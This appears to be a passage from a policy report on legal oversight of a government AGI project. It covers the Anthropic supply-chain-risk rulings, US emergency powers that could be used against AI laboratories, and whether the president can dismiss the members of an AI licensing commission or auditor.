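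Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using the company's products. About an hour later Hegseth announced that Anthropic was a "supply chain risk" and that no military contractor could do business with it. The formal designations followed on 3 March under two different laws, and Anthropic had to challenge each one in a different court.

| | The law in the California case (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | The law in the Washington case (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
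|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add functions or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Safeguards | The secretary must explain to Congress why milder measures would not work | The company gets notice and a chance to reply first, unless an urgent security need justifies delay |
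| Where to sue | A federal trial court | Only the federal appeals court in Washington, within 60 days |

In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (27 August 2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. Judge Rita Lin called the government's record "slim". The government's whole rationale was a four-page memorandum that Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating the contract, wrote one business day after Hegseth announced the result. The department's own rules required a risk assessment from a different official, the under secretary for intelligence.

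Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation. But Anthropic showed that it could not access a model once the department had installed it, and the government did not dispute this. The government then argued that Anthropic might secretly corrupt a future version, but conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other opaque AI model. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic, which Michael's memorandum linked to the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

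Lin concluded that officials had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, in breach of the First Amendment. She based this partly on an email that Michael sent the company on 4 March, a day after the designation, saying that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. She also found that the government should have given Anthropic a hearing first, and that the law was aimed at covert sabotage, not open disagreement about contract terms. Hegseth had also skipped a safeguard meant for Congress, because his notices to it did not discuss any milder measures. The government conceded that he had no authority to ban contractors from all business with Anthropic.

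On 25 September 2026, the D.C. Circuit appeals court ruled two to one against Anthropic in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the department had "ample support" for excluding Claude. Anthropic admits that it trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and Claude had refused some that government users requested. A dispute over whether Anthropic's terms allowed the military to use Claude in an operation abroad had also left the department unsure whether Claude would work when needed.

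Lin had considered similar evidence and given it little weight. She noted that a health agency had its requests refused because it was using the ordinary commercial version, and that Anthropic had confirmed it did not object to the military operation. The D.C. majority was more willing to let the department draw its own conclusions. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, quotes the majority in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) as calling for "more deference" on assessments of national security. Lin accepted that she owed the government deference, but found that even maximum deference would not save a designation when nobody could give a reason to expect sabotage.

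The different results probably had more to do with the wording of the two laws than with deference. The majority read "manipulate" in the 2018 law to mean operating or controlling something skilfully, so Anthropic's motive did not matter. On that reading, a company that openly builds limits into its product can be a supply chain risk, and the department needs much less evidence to show it. The law in Lin's case required an "adversary", which made Anthropic's intentions much harder to ignore.

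Judge Karen Henderson dissented on this point. She read the 2018 law as aimed at "nefarious actors" who use deception, and objected that the majority's reading would make a contractor a risk for being willing and able to enforce its own terms. At the May hearing, she had said that she saw no evidence of malice and that the designation was "a spectacular overreach", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

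The two rulings come closest to conflicting on the constitutional claims. The D.C. majority held that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for supporting AI regulation. Lin found that officials wanted to punish Anthropic for its public criticism. But she was also judging the president's order to every agency and Hegseth's ban on private dealings, which went far beyond one department's purchases. On the right to a hearing, the majority found it sufficient that the department had notified Anthropic promptly and let it respond afterwards. Lin saw no urgency that could excuse acting before Anthropic could respond. Both results could stand, with the narrower exclusion lawful and the wider punishment unlawful.

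On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its ruling, before either the same three judges or the full court. Anthropic argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to a blog report that quotes the petition, Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had apparently not answered by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case. Morse relies on a short record of three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings for the executive.

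Both courts reviewed how the government treated a supplier. They did not decide whether the military may use AI for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, and under both rulings the department can still buy from a company that does not restrict those uses.

### How much should judges defer?

Judges are generalists, and a wrong guess about a military risk could get people killed. The D.C. Circuit gave this concern a lot of weight in April, when it refused to suspend the designation while the case went on. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a case history, the court balanced a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial management of how the military obtains vital AI during an active conflict. Litigation also exposes secrets to lawyers, clerks and witnesses, even when nobody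 intends to leak them.

Supporters of deference also argue from democracy. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* describes the America First Policy Institute's brief, the only outside brief supporting the government in the Washington case. It argues that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the American people, and that a supplier able to withhold technology can endanger an operation without intending to. The second point is hard to dismiss, because a military that relied on one company's AGI would have good reason to worry that the company could switch it off or limit it.

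The argument that judges should defer to the government's expertise is only as strong as the expertise that went into the decision. Michael's main technical fear turned out to be wrong, and the department could have learned this by asking Anthropic before it acted. Just Security's *Deference Should Follow Expertise, Not Pretext* argues more broadly that judges should not defer when the stated reason is a cover for another one. The Supreme Court's record on this is mixed. In 2018 it upheld Trump's ban on travel from several mainly Muslim countries despite his hostile remarks about Muslims, but in 2019 it rejected a contrived reason for asking about citizenship in the census.

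Secrecy is a better reason for closed hearings than for no review. Judges on the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court have read classified applications since the late 1970s. They usually hear only the government's side, though, and a judge alone with a technical file might struggle to spot what was missing from it. Voters can hold a president responsible only for decisions they know about, so if courts defer to elected officials on a secret programme, neither courts nor voters can hold those officials to account.

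Judicial deference seems most reasonable when officials are predicting what a foreign enemy will do. It seems least reasonable when the question is what a statute means or why an official acted, since judges are used to answering both.

### Which claims could reach judgement?

An AI company that the government punishes openly has the best chance in court. Anthropic could point to a public order, billions of dollars at stake and a record that the government had filed on the court's open docket. Lin blocked the measures just 17 days after the company sued. A company that received a public order to hand over its chips would be in a similar position, at least on whether any law allowed the order.

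The government could make even a company's case harder by keeping more of it secret. The law in the California case lets the secretary limit what he discloses about a designation, and if he does, it bars some court review. An article on Lawfare argues that this bar may cover only the decision to withhold information and cannot protect an action the law never authorised. The courts did not have to settle this in Anthropic's case because the government disclosed its reasons.

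A criminal defendant would also have some leverage. If an AGI system produced the evidence against the defendant, and the defence needed secret information about how the system worked, a judge could make the government choose between disclosing enough for a fair trial and losing some or all of its case. But prosecutors decide which cases to bring, so they could avoid the ones that would expose the programme.

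A person whom the government put on a watch list or refused a security clearance because of the system's output could at least show an injury. Whether a judge ever ruled on the case would depend on how much evidence could still be used after the government invoked the privilege. The journalist's case would probably fail at the start unless the government confirmed that the programme existed and used private emails. The contractor with a secret safety term, the taxpayer and the senator would have little chance of success.

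The weakest legal claim may be that the programme is too dangerous to continue. The danger would fall on nearly everyone, but it would be uncertain and in the future, so a court following *Clapper* would probably not find it "certainly impending". The judge would also have to second-guess the government on the kind of prediction where courts defer to it most. If several states ran the programme through an international body, the body's immunity from national courts could block a lawsuit even by a company with a clear injury. Under a national programme, a judge might prevent the government from seizing a laboratory or punishing a critic, but have no case in which to consider whether anyone should be building the system.

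## What could a government do under emergency powers?

A judge deciding whether the government may take over an AI laboratory would first look for a law that allows it. Congress has passed more than a hundred laws that give the president extra powers in an emergency. Most of them apply only after the president declares an emergency, which takes just a signature. Three American laws matter most for laboratories, chips, data centres and networks. Officials also keep secret draft orders ready for the worst emergencies.

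| Power | What triggers it | What it permits | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act (1950) | The president judges it "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense" | Making companies accept government contracts and fill them first; allocating scarce supplies; loans, purchases and subsidies | The president withdraws the order, or Congress lets the Act expire |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (1977) | The president declares an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes mainly from abroad | Investigating, blocking or compelling dealings in property in which a foreign country or citizen has an interest | The president ends the emergency or fails to renew it each year, or Congress ends it by law |
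| Section 706 of the Communications Act (1934) | For radio, the president proclaims a war, a threat of war or another national emergency; for wires, only a war or threat of war | Closing stations and networks or taking control of them, with compensation | For wires, six months after the war or threat ends; for radio, no separate deadline |
| Presidential emergency action documents | The president signs one | Whatever existing law or the Constitution already allows | Depends on the law behind each order |

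### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act is the easiest of these to use on an AI company, because the president doesn't have to declare an emergency. The government could order a cloud provider or chipmaker to serve an AGI project before its other customers. It can also demand information. In October 2023 President Biden used the Act in an executive order to make AI companies report on how they trained and tested their most powerful models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

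The Act sets conditions for controlling the general distribution of a material. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the president must find that the material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot get enough of it without real hardship in the civilian market. These conditions would matter most if a project wanted most of the country's advanced chips.

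The Defense Production Act now defines "national defence" broadly. Testimony to the House Financial Services Committee (2025) says Congress has widened the definition and made energy a strategic material under the Act. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reports that the Trump administration has put the Act's money into a gas pipeline, coal-fired power stations and power lines. The president had formally found grid equipment "essential to the national defense", and a president could easily write a similar finding for data centres. *The Defense Production Act* (Grabow, 2026), an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the law a "general-purpose tool of presidential economic intervention" for both parties.

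The 1950 version of the Act let the president seize property, but Congress allowed that power to lapse in 1953, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. The Selective Service Act of 1948 still allows the government to take over a plant whose owner refuses a compulsory order for military supplies. It is unclear whether an AI model would count as military supplies.

Most powers under the Defense Production Act expire unless Congress renews them, so either chamber can end them by not acting. In practice, Congress puts the renewals in larger bills that few members want to defeat. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) reports that a defence bill moved the expiry date from January to 30 September 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), drafted for a stopgap spending law, moved it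 again to 11 December. A member who objected to using the Act on AI companies would have had to vote against funding the government. The stopgap law passed the Senate by 90 votes to 6 and the House by 370 to 48, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*.

Even a lapse in the Defense Production Act might not matter much. The Act was out of force from October 1990 to August 1991, throughout the fighting in the Gulf War, and the government placed its priority orders under other laws.

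In April 2026 a House committee voted 41 to 0 for a bill that would limit compulsory orders to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. It had no Senate counterpart by August. The bill would also close a loophole that lets the president waive the requirement to notify Congress before the Act's loans pass $50 million. The president can use this waiver during any declared national emergency, and the United States has been in at least one since 1979.

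### The threat to compel Anthropic

The dispute over Claude came close to testing the Act. On 24 February 2026, Hegseth met Amodei and Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck. The government did not contest Heck's account of the meeting. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns about surveillance and autonomous weapons "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised these concerns and would never hold a veto over the department.

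He said that if Anthropic still refused on 27 February, the department would either exclude it as a supply chain risk or use the Act to designate it essential to national security and compel it to supply an unrestricted Claude. Judge Lin noted that these threats contradicted each other, and counted this as evidence that officials did not really fear sabotage.

Hegseth chose to exclude Anthropic rather than compel it, so no court ruled on compulsion. Anthropic would have had a decent argument against such an order. Commerce Department rules let a company reject a priority order if the buyer will not meet the company's regular terms of sale, or if the company does not supply the item. Anthropic could have said that its usage policy was a regular term and that it had never sold an unrestricted Claude.

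Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the policy, so the government could have replied that it wanted the same product under a different contract. An order to retrain Claude to stop refusing certain tasks would be harder to defend, because Anthropic's engineers would have to build something new.

### Foreign property, networks and secret orders

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) would let the government freeze a foreign investor's shares in an AI company or stop the company from dealing with customers abroad. The law covers property in which a foreigner has "any interest", and an aggressive administration might stretch that phrase to claim power over any AI company with foreign shareholders. But freezing property does not transfer ownership, and the law allows confiscation only in narrow circumstances involving armed hostilities or an attack on the country. The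 law also exempts "informational materials". Federal judges relied partly on that exemption in 2020 when they blocked Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok, and an AI company could argue that it covers a model's answers too.

Congress wrote section 706 of the Communications Act for radio, telegraph and telephone, and lawyers disagree about how much of the internet it covers. On a broad reading, the president could cut a laboratory off from its customers or put a network operator under government control during a threat of war. The section doesn't obviously let officials copy a laboratory's model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

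Presidential emergency action documents are orders, proclamations and messages to Congress that officials draft in advance for the president to sign. The practice began under Eisenhower as preparation for a nuclear attack. The government has never published one, and there is no public record of a president signing one. Older records describe drafts for censoring the news and detaining people considered dangerous. Papers from George W. Bush's presidential library suggest that officials had prepared at least one such document to implement section 706.

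A draft emergency order creates no new legal power, so once it was signed, a company could challenge it like any other order. But Congress doesn't routinely see these drafts, and it cannot amend a law to rule out a use it doesn't know about.

### Why Congress rarely ends an emergency

Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976 to control declared emergencies. *Reforming the National Emergencies Act*, by the government watchdog POGO, describes two original safeguards. An emergency expired after a year unless the president renewed it, and the two chambers of Congress could end one at any time by a resolution that didn't need the president's signature. The Supreme Court ended the second safeguard in 1983, when it ruled against such resolutions in *INS v. Chadha*.

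Before *Chadha*, simple majorities in both chambers could end an emergency. Congress amended the Act in 1985 to require a joint resolution, which the president can veto. The Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025) quotes the sponsor, Senator Charles Mathias, as saying that Congress could express its power fully by either method. He was too optimistic, because overriding a veto takes two thirds of both chambers. If everyone votes, 34 senators or 146 members of the House can keep an emergency going for as long as the president wants it.

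By February 2025, members of Congress had introduced 16 resolutions to end an emergency, and Congress had taken some action on 13. The only one that became law ended the COVID-19 emergency in 2023, a month before the Biden administration planned to end it. In 2019 Congress voted twice to end Trump's emergency on the southern border, and he vetoed both resolutions. The House vote to override the first veto was 248 to 181, 38 votes short of the required two-thirds majority.

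In February 2026 the House passed a resolution, *Relating to a national emergency by the President on February 1, 2025*, which would have ended the emergency behind Trump's tariffs on Canada. It went to a Senate committee the next day. The Cato Institute noted that no resolution against the tariff emergencies had won a veto-proof majority.

Emergencies therefore accumulate. Dozens were in force in early 2026, including one that President Carter declared in 1979 over the hostages in Iran. The first 33 entries in the Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* run from that one to the terrorist attacks of September 2001. Nine of them were still in force in June 2026, and a tenth seems never to have formally ended. Many of these emergencies support sanctions that Congress is happy to keep, which partly explains the low number of terminations.

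The National Emergencies Act's expedited procedure for ending an emergency would also be slow for a fast takeoff. In each chamber, a committee has 15 days to report and the chamber then has three days to vote, so the two chambers can take up to 36 days, not counting any negotiation between them or a veto. A chamber can also vote to suspend the timetable, as the House did for the border emergency in 2019. The Act requires Congress to consider a vote on each emergency every six months, but the Congressional Research Service found no sign that it does so consistently.

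One reform bill in the U.S. Congress would make an emergency lapse after 20 session days in each chamber unless Congress passed a law approving it. The president would need a majority in Congress to continue an emergency, whereas opponents now need two thirds to end one.

### What the Supreme Court has refused to allow

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Defense Production Act still contained a seizure power, but the government told the Supreme Court that the Act's procedure was too cumbersome for the crisis. Truman relied on his own constitutional authority instead. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Court ruled against him by six votes to three, 55 days after the order.

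Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion supplied the test that courts still use:

1. The president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action.
2. When Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, there is a "zone of twilight" in which the outcome depends on circumstances.
3. The president's power is weakest against the will of Congress, when only powers that the Constitution gives the president alone can justify the action.

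A priority order for computing time would probably have Congress's authority behind it, since the Defense Production Act covers services as well as goods. Seizing a laboratory without relying on a statute would look much more like Truman's seizure of the steel mills, especially because Congress let the Act's seizure power lapse in 1953. The government could answer that letting a power lapse is not the same as forbidding it, which would at least put the seizure in the "zone of twilight", where Congress has neither granted nor denied the power.

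President Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, and used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to put tariffs on imports from nearly every country. The law lets the president "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property but does not mention tariffs. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, the U.S. Supreme Court held on 20 February 2026, by six votes to three, that those words do not include a power to tax.

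The majority split over the major questions doctrine, under which a president who claims vast power needs clear authorisation from Congress. Chief Justice Roberts relied on the doctrine and rejected an exception for emergency laws, but only Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined that part of his opinion. Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough to decide the case. A future court is therefore not bound to apply the doctrine to an AI emergency.

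The case helps a laboratory that argues, for instance, that a power to prioritise government contracts does not include a power to run the company. It helps much less against an order that uses a power Congress did name, such as the president's power under IEEPA to "block" or "compel" transactions in foreign property. Roberts stressed that in peacetime only Congress may tax, whereas the president has some independent authority over foreign affairs and defence. The Court did not decide whether judges may question the declaration of an emergency, and the government says they may not.

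The tariff ruling came about a year after Trump declared the first of these emergencies, and the government collected the tariffs in the meantime. It can refund that money, but if officials had copied a company's model weights during that year, returning the original files would not undo the copying.

### Do written limits restrain governments?

The US Constitution has almost no emergency provisions. It allows the suspension of habeas corpus, the right to challenge one's detention in court, during rebellion or invasion, and leaves most other emergency powers to ordinary laws. *Emergencies: On the Misuse of Government Powers* (2022), by the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt, reports that about nine in ten of the world's constitutions have explicit emergency provisions.

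Bjørnskov and Voigt scored constitutions on how easily a government can declare an emergency and how much extra power it then gains. They compared these scores with deaths in natural disasters, controlling for each disaster's severity, and with how well governments respected human rights afterwards. Disasters suit this test fairly well because governments do not choose when they happen.

Emergency powers are meant to save lives, but a comparison between countries found that more people died in disasters where the constitution gave the executive more advantages during an emergency. Rights also suffered more where declaring an emergency was easier. The authors think the most likely explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext for expanding their power. However, countries with permissive constitutions may also be badly run for other reasons. The results suggest that the wording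 of emergency clauses matters, but they don't show that a stricter clause would hold in a race to AGI.

The American law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule doubt that legal limits restrain presidents much. In *The Executive Unbound* (2010), they argue that crises move too fast for legislatures and courts, so Congress hands over broad powers and judges defer. They think politics restrains presidents instead. Presidents need the public to support and believe them, which gives them reasons to explain themselves, consult opponents and appoint people from the other party. The record of the National Emergencies Act fits this account well.

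Richard Pildes objects in *Law and the President* (2012) that presidents usually do treat the law as binding, and that breaking it hurts them politically. Aziz Huq argued in the same year that law and politics cannot be neatly separated, because legal rules and institutions help opponents organise. The tariff case supports them, since much of Trump's economic policy depended on those tariffs and he still lost. Truman also returned the steel mills despite fearing a strike, which then began.

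In an AGI project, a seizure or a public threat like Hegseth's could trigger both political and legal checks, but a secret priority order to a willing cloud provider would probably trigger neither.

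## Can the people who oversee the project be dismissed?

A secret order to a cloud provider could escape the notice of Congress, the courts and voters, but an official watchdog with access to the project's files might notice it. Whether the watchdog objects depends partly on who can dismiss them. An inspector who could lose their job over an unwelcome finding has a reason to soften it, even without a threat. The Supreme Court described this effect in *Trump v. Cook* (2026), a case about the board of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. The Court reasoned that if any alleged misstep could be a pretext for removing a board member, the member would surely know it, and that knowledge would affect what they said and how they voted.

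The usual American remedy has been for-cause removal protection, which lets the president dismiss an official only for stated reasons, such as neglect of duty. On 29 June 2026, the day it decided *Cook*, the Supreme Court ruled that Congress cannot give this protection to the heads of ordinary regulatory agencies.

### From Myers to Slaughter

The Constitution sets out how the president appoints senior officials, but it mentions only impeachment as a way to remove them. In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Supreme Court held that the president's "executive power" includes the power to dismiss officials. President Wilson had fired the postmaster of Portland, Oregon, without the Senate consent required by an 1876 law, which the Court struck down.

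Nine years later the Court allowed a large exception. President Roosevelt had fired William Humphrey, a conservative member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, without giving any of the reasons the law required. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Court unanimously ruled against Roosevelt. It described the commission's work as partly like a legislature's and partly like a court's, and concluded that Congress could protect the people who did it from being fired without such a reason.

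Congress later created dozens of such agencies, usually with several members, long terms and seats for both parties. One is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors and is probably the closest existing model for a body that would license AI training. In 2020 and 2021 the Court refused to extend the exception to agencies with a single director, but commissions kept their protection.

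In March 2025 President Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic members, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued, and in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) the Supreme Court ruled against her 6–3 and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*.

Chief Justice Roberts's argument for the majority has three main steps:

1. The Constitution gives all executive power to one president, so officials who use that power are the president's assistants and must answer to him. The first Congress accepted this in 1789, when it set up the first departments.
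2. *Humphrey's Executor* depended on the claim that the FTC used no executive power. The Court had already abandoned that claim, since an agency that carries out a law against private parties is using executive power.
3. Congress cannot gain a power by using it for a long time. The Court had rejected a similar argument in *Chadha*, when it ended the resolutions that Congress used to overturn executive decisions.

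Justice Sotomayor's dissent, which Justices Kagan and Jackson joined, disputed the majority's account of the history. She pointed out that early Congresses made some bodies partly independent of the president, and that the founders disagreed about removal. In her view, the Constitution's silence leaves the question to Congress and the president, who had settled it together for more than a century. She also accused the majority of a "bait and switch", because Congress had given these agencies great power on the understanding that the president would not fully control them.

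For an AI regulator, Sotomayor's most important point is the practical one that reserving seats for the other party does little if the president can dismiss the people in them. After the 2025 dismissals, the FTC had only two members, both Republicans.

### Why the Federal Reserve kept its protection

President Trump tried to fire Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, in August 2025 over an accusation of mortgage fraud. The Court let her stay in office while she challenged the dismissal. Roberts wrote this opinion too, but the vote was five to four, with Justice Kavanaugh and the three *Slaughter* dissenters joining him.

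The majority placed the Federal Reserve in the tradition of the national banks that Congress chartered in 1791 and 1816. Presidents did not control those banks, because the founders feared that politicians would manipulate the currency. Sotomayor asked why the same reasoning should stop at monetary policy, and the majority had no detailed answer. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) suggests that other officials may need their own founding-era precedent, and it is hard to think of one for an AI regulator.

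The Court decided only that Cook was entitled to see the evidence and reply before the president dismissed her. It said that "cause" must be something fairly serious, not an excuse to find a "more congenial" replacement, but did not decide whether the accusation against her would qualify. Axios' *2 Supreme Court rulings treat the Fed as an exception* (2026) notes that a president who builds the case more carefully might still succeed.

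### What would this mean for an AI commission?

Suppose Congress creates a five-member commission that licenses the training of powerful AI models and can halt training runs that look dangerous. Hastings-Woodhouse's board of technical experts would have much the same power. Whether Congress could protect the commissioners from dismissal would now depend on their duties.

| Function | What the commission would do | Could the president dismiss its members at will? |
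|---|---|---|
| Rules | Set binding safety standards for training | Yes |
| Adjudication | Grant or revoke licences, order a halt, impose fines | Almost certainly |
| Lawsuits | Ask a judge to stop or penalise a laboratory | Yes |
| Advice | Report on risks to Congress and the president | Unsettled, but Congress could perhaps forbid it in clear words |
| Audit | Test models, inspect records and publish findings | Unsettled, and more likely if the auditors can also punish |

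*Slaughter* settles the first three fairly clearly, because the majority named binding rules, in-house adjudication and government lawsuits as the FTC's executive powers. It left open the status of specialised courts such as the Tax Court. A separate tribunal that only heard appeals from laboratories might therefore be protected, but the chance is probably small. In December 2025 the D.C. Circuit had already ruled that the president could dismiss members of two boards that mainly decide employment disputes, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Wins Independent Agency Firing Fight at DC Circuit* (2025).

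Congress has a better chance of protecting overseers from dismissal if they only advise and audit. The Supreme Court cited an earlier decision that distinguished the power to sue from powers to investigate and inform, which may only help Congress legislate. But a body that also had even one executive power would probably lose its protection altogether, because that power would make its members the president's subordinates. Congress would do better to give the audits to a separate office.

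If Congress protected the licensing commissioners from dismissal anyway, a court would probably strike out the protection and leave the commission's powers in place. The Supreme Court has done this with similar laws, although the law firm Paul, Weiss notes that *Slaughter* did not decide the point for the FTC. The president would then control a body that could refuse a licence to any AI laboratory in the country. Justice Gorsuch, who joined the majority, warned that Congress could hardly take such powers back, because a president would veto any attempt to do so.

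The FTC may be an early example of this. Within days of the ruling, it issued an AI policy claiming that federal law could override some state AI laws. *The Federal Trade Commission After Trump v. Slaughter* (Branch, 2026) observes that the policy closely follows the administration's AI agenda. The two remaining commissioners may well have agreed with that agenda, so the timing doesn't prove that they feared dismissal.

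All this assumes that private companies do the training. If the government ran the project itself, a protected commission would give orders to the president's staff, perhaps inside the military. The Court would probably find that even harder to accept.

### The watchdogs dismissed in 2025

Inspectors general are officials inside government departments who look for waste, fraud and abuse. The president could always dismiss them for almost any reason, but had to give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed explanation for each dismissal. On 24 January 2025 the White House dismissed more than a dozen (17, according to CBS News) in a two-sentence email that mentioned "changing priorities". They included Robert Storch, the inspector general of the Defense Department, where a secret AGI project would most likely sit.

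Eight of the inspectors general Trump fired sued. In September 2025, Judge Ana Reyes ruled that he had broken the law, which she called "obvious", but she refused to reinstate them. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*, she reasoned that they had lost at most a 30-day notice period, after which the president could lawfully have dismissed them again. She postponed a decision on any other remedy, such as back pay, until the Supreme Court had decided *Slaughter*. FedManager's *Federal Judge Rules President Trump Violated Law in Firing Inspectors General* adds that the Senate had confirmed some of their successors by the time of her ruling.

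The notice rule was meant to give Congress a month to object to an inspector's dismissal while the inspector was still at work. If an inspector is dismissed without notice and a court will not reinstate them, Congress loses that opportunity.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board would be a natural model for an AI auditor. Its five members review secret counterterrorism programmes and report on the programmes' effects on privacy, but they cannot stop a programme or fine anybody. On 21 January 2025 the White House told the board's Democratic members to resign within two days. Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten refused, and the White House dismissed them. The chair was already due to leave, so only one member, a Republican, remained. According to The Record, the board could then neither open nor close a project, although its staff could continue work that the members had already approved.

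LeBlanc and Felten won at first. The statute had no provision on whether the president could dismiss them, but on 21 May 2025 Judge Reggie Walton ruled that the board's independent design implied protection from dismissal, and he ordered their reinstatement. An appeals panel suspended the order on 1 July in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025). Two of the panel's three judges, Katsas and Rao, later formed the majority against Anthropic.

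The panel reasoned that senior officials serve at the president's pleasure unless a statute clearly provides otherwise, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary, *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*. The court later put the appeal on hold to wait for *Slaughter*. So it remains unclear whether Congress can protect the members of a body that only advises and reports from dismissal, but a statute for an AI auditor should at least state that protection explicitly.

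### Designs that could survive

Congress can still regulate how a commission makes decisions, even if it cannot stop the president from choosing who sits on it. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned Congress's power to set general rules of procedure for agencies. It suggests that a quorum (a minimum number of members who must be present) and a supermajority vote would suit a commission.

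The effect of a quorum depends on whether the project can proceed when the commission cannot meet. Suppose three of the five members must be present, and the president dismisses three. If the project may train its next model unless the commission objects, the dismissals free it from oversight. If training needs the commission's approval, the same dismissals halt the project, because the commission cannot approve anything until the president gets replacements through the Senate.

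Dismissals can also defeat a supermajority rule. Suppose approval takes four votes out of five, and no party may hold more than three seats. At least one member from outside the president's party must then agree. This safeguard works only if the threshold is based on all five seats, including vacant ones. If the law requires four fifths of the members currently serving, the president can dismiss the two from the other party and win approval with the remaining three.

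The Congressional Research Service warns that these rules could leave an agency unable to act quickly, or at all. Delay or deadlock may be acceptable when the agency is deciding whether to train a more dangerous model, but it would be a serious fault when the agency needs to order a stop. Congress could therefore require four votes to approve a training run and only two to halt one. But members who voted to halt a run would know that the president could dismiss them the next day.

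Senate confirmation alone offers less protection. Senators can reject a nominee who seems too close to the project, or refuse to confirm anyone until they get information about it. Once a nominee takes office, the Senate has no say in their dismissal. The check is also weak when the president's party controls the Senate and its members want the project to succeed.

Congress could instead put the auditor in its own branch. The head of the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, serves for 15 years, and the president cannot dismiss them. However, the Supreme Court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that an official whom Congress can remove may not exercise executive power, so an AI auditor there could inspect the project and report on it but not license or halt it. Congress could partly make up for this by requiring the project to file its plans with the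 auditor and wait 30 days before training, much as the Atomic Energy Commission had to wait for the Joint Committee.

Placing an overseer in the legislative branch may not prevent a dispute over their dismissal. Shira Perlmutter runs the Copyright Office, which is part of the Library of Congress. The administration tried to dismiss her in May 2025, a day after her office released a draft report that questioned some uses of copyrighted work to train AI. The Congressional Research Service reports that the Supreme Court let her remain in office during her lawsuit, without ruling on whether the dismissal was lawful. Unlike a pure auditor, her office also has regulatory duties.

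Federal judges have the strongest protection from dismissal, because only Congress can remove them, through impeachment. A law could require the project to get a judge's order before each large training run, as intelligence agencies do for some surveillance. The judge could check whether the project had completed the tests the law required. Deciding whether the model was safe enough would be much further from a judge's normal work, and a court might hold that the Constitution doesn't allow judges to do it.

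Judges could also appoint a technical expert to inspect the project. In 1988 the Supreme Court upheld an arrangement in which judges appointed a prosecutor who was protected from dismissal, because the prosecutor was an "inferior officer" with limited duties. *Slaughter* did not overrule that decision, but its reasoning could apply to lower-ranking officials too. In a related case, a full appeals court agreed in June to consider whether the attorney general can dismiss immigration judges without restriction, according to Bloomberg Government's *Immigration Judges Get Full Federal Circuit Review of DOJ Firing* (2026).

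### The democratic case for dismissal

The power to dismiss officials can be a form of accountability. Roberts argued in *Slaughter* that when one president is responsible for everything the executive branch does, voters know "whom to blame—and whom to fire." If five experts with secure jobs approved a dangerous model, or blocked a useful one for years, no elected official would have to answer for it. This is a serious objection to a licensing commission, because few decisions would matter more to voters than whether to build AGI.

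Independence also doesn't guarantee neutral expertise. Gorsuch pointed out that Humphrey owed his seat mostly to party loyalty, and perhaps to his ties with a timber industry that the FTC had investigated. Roberts added that officials who are independent of the president often become more dependent on Congress. That may not be an improvement, since Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy promoted the industry it was supposed to watch.

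Sotomayor replied that presidents influenced these agencies anyway by choosing the members and the chair. The FTC's priorities changed noticeably from one administration to the next. For-cause protection slowed that influence but did not remove it.

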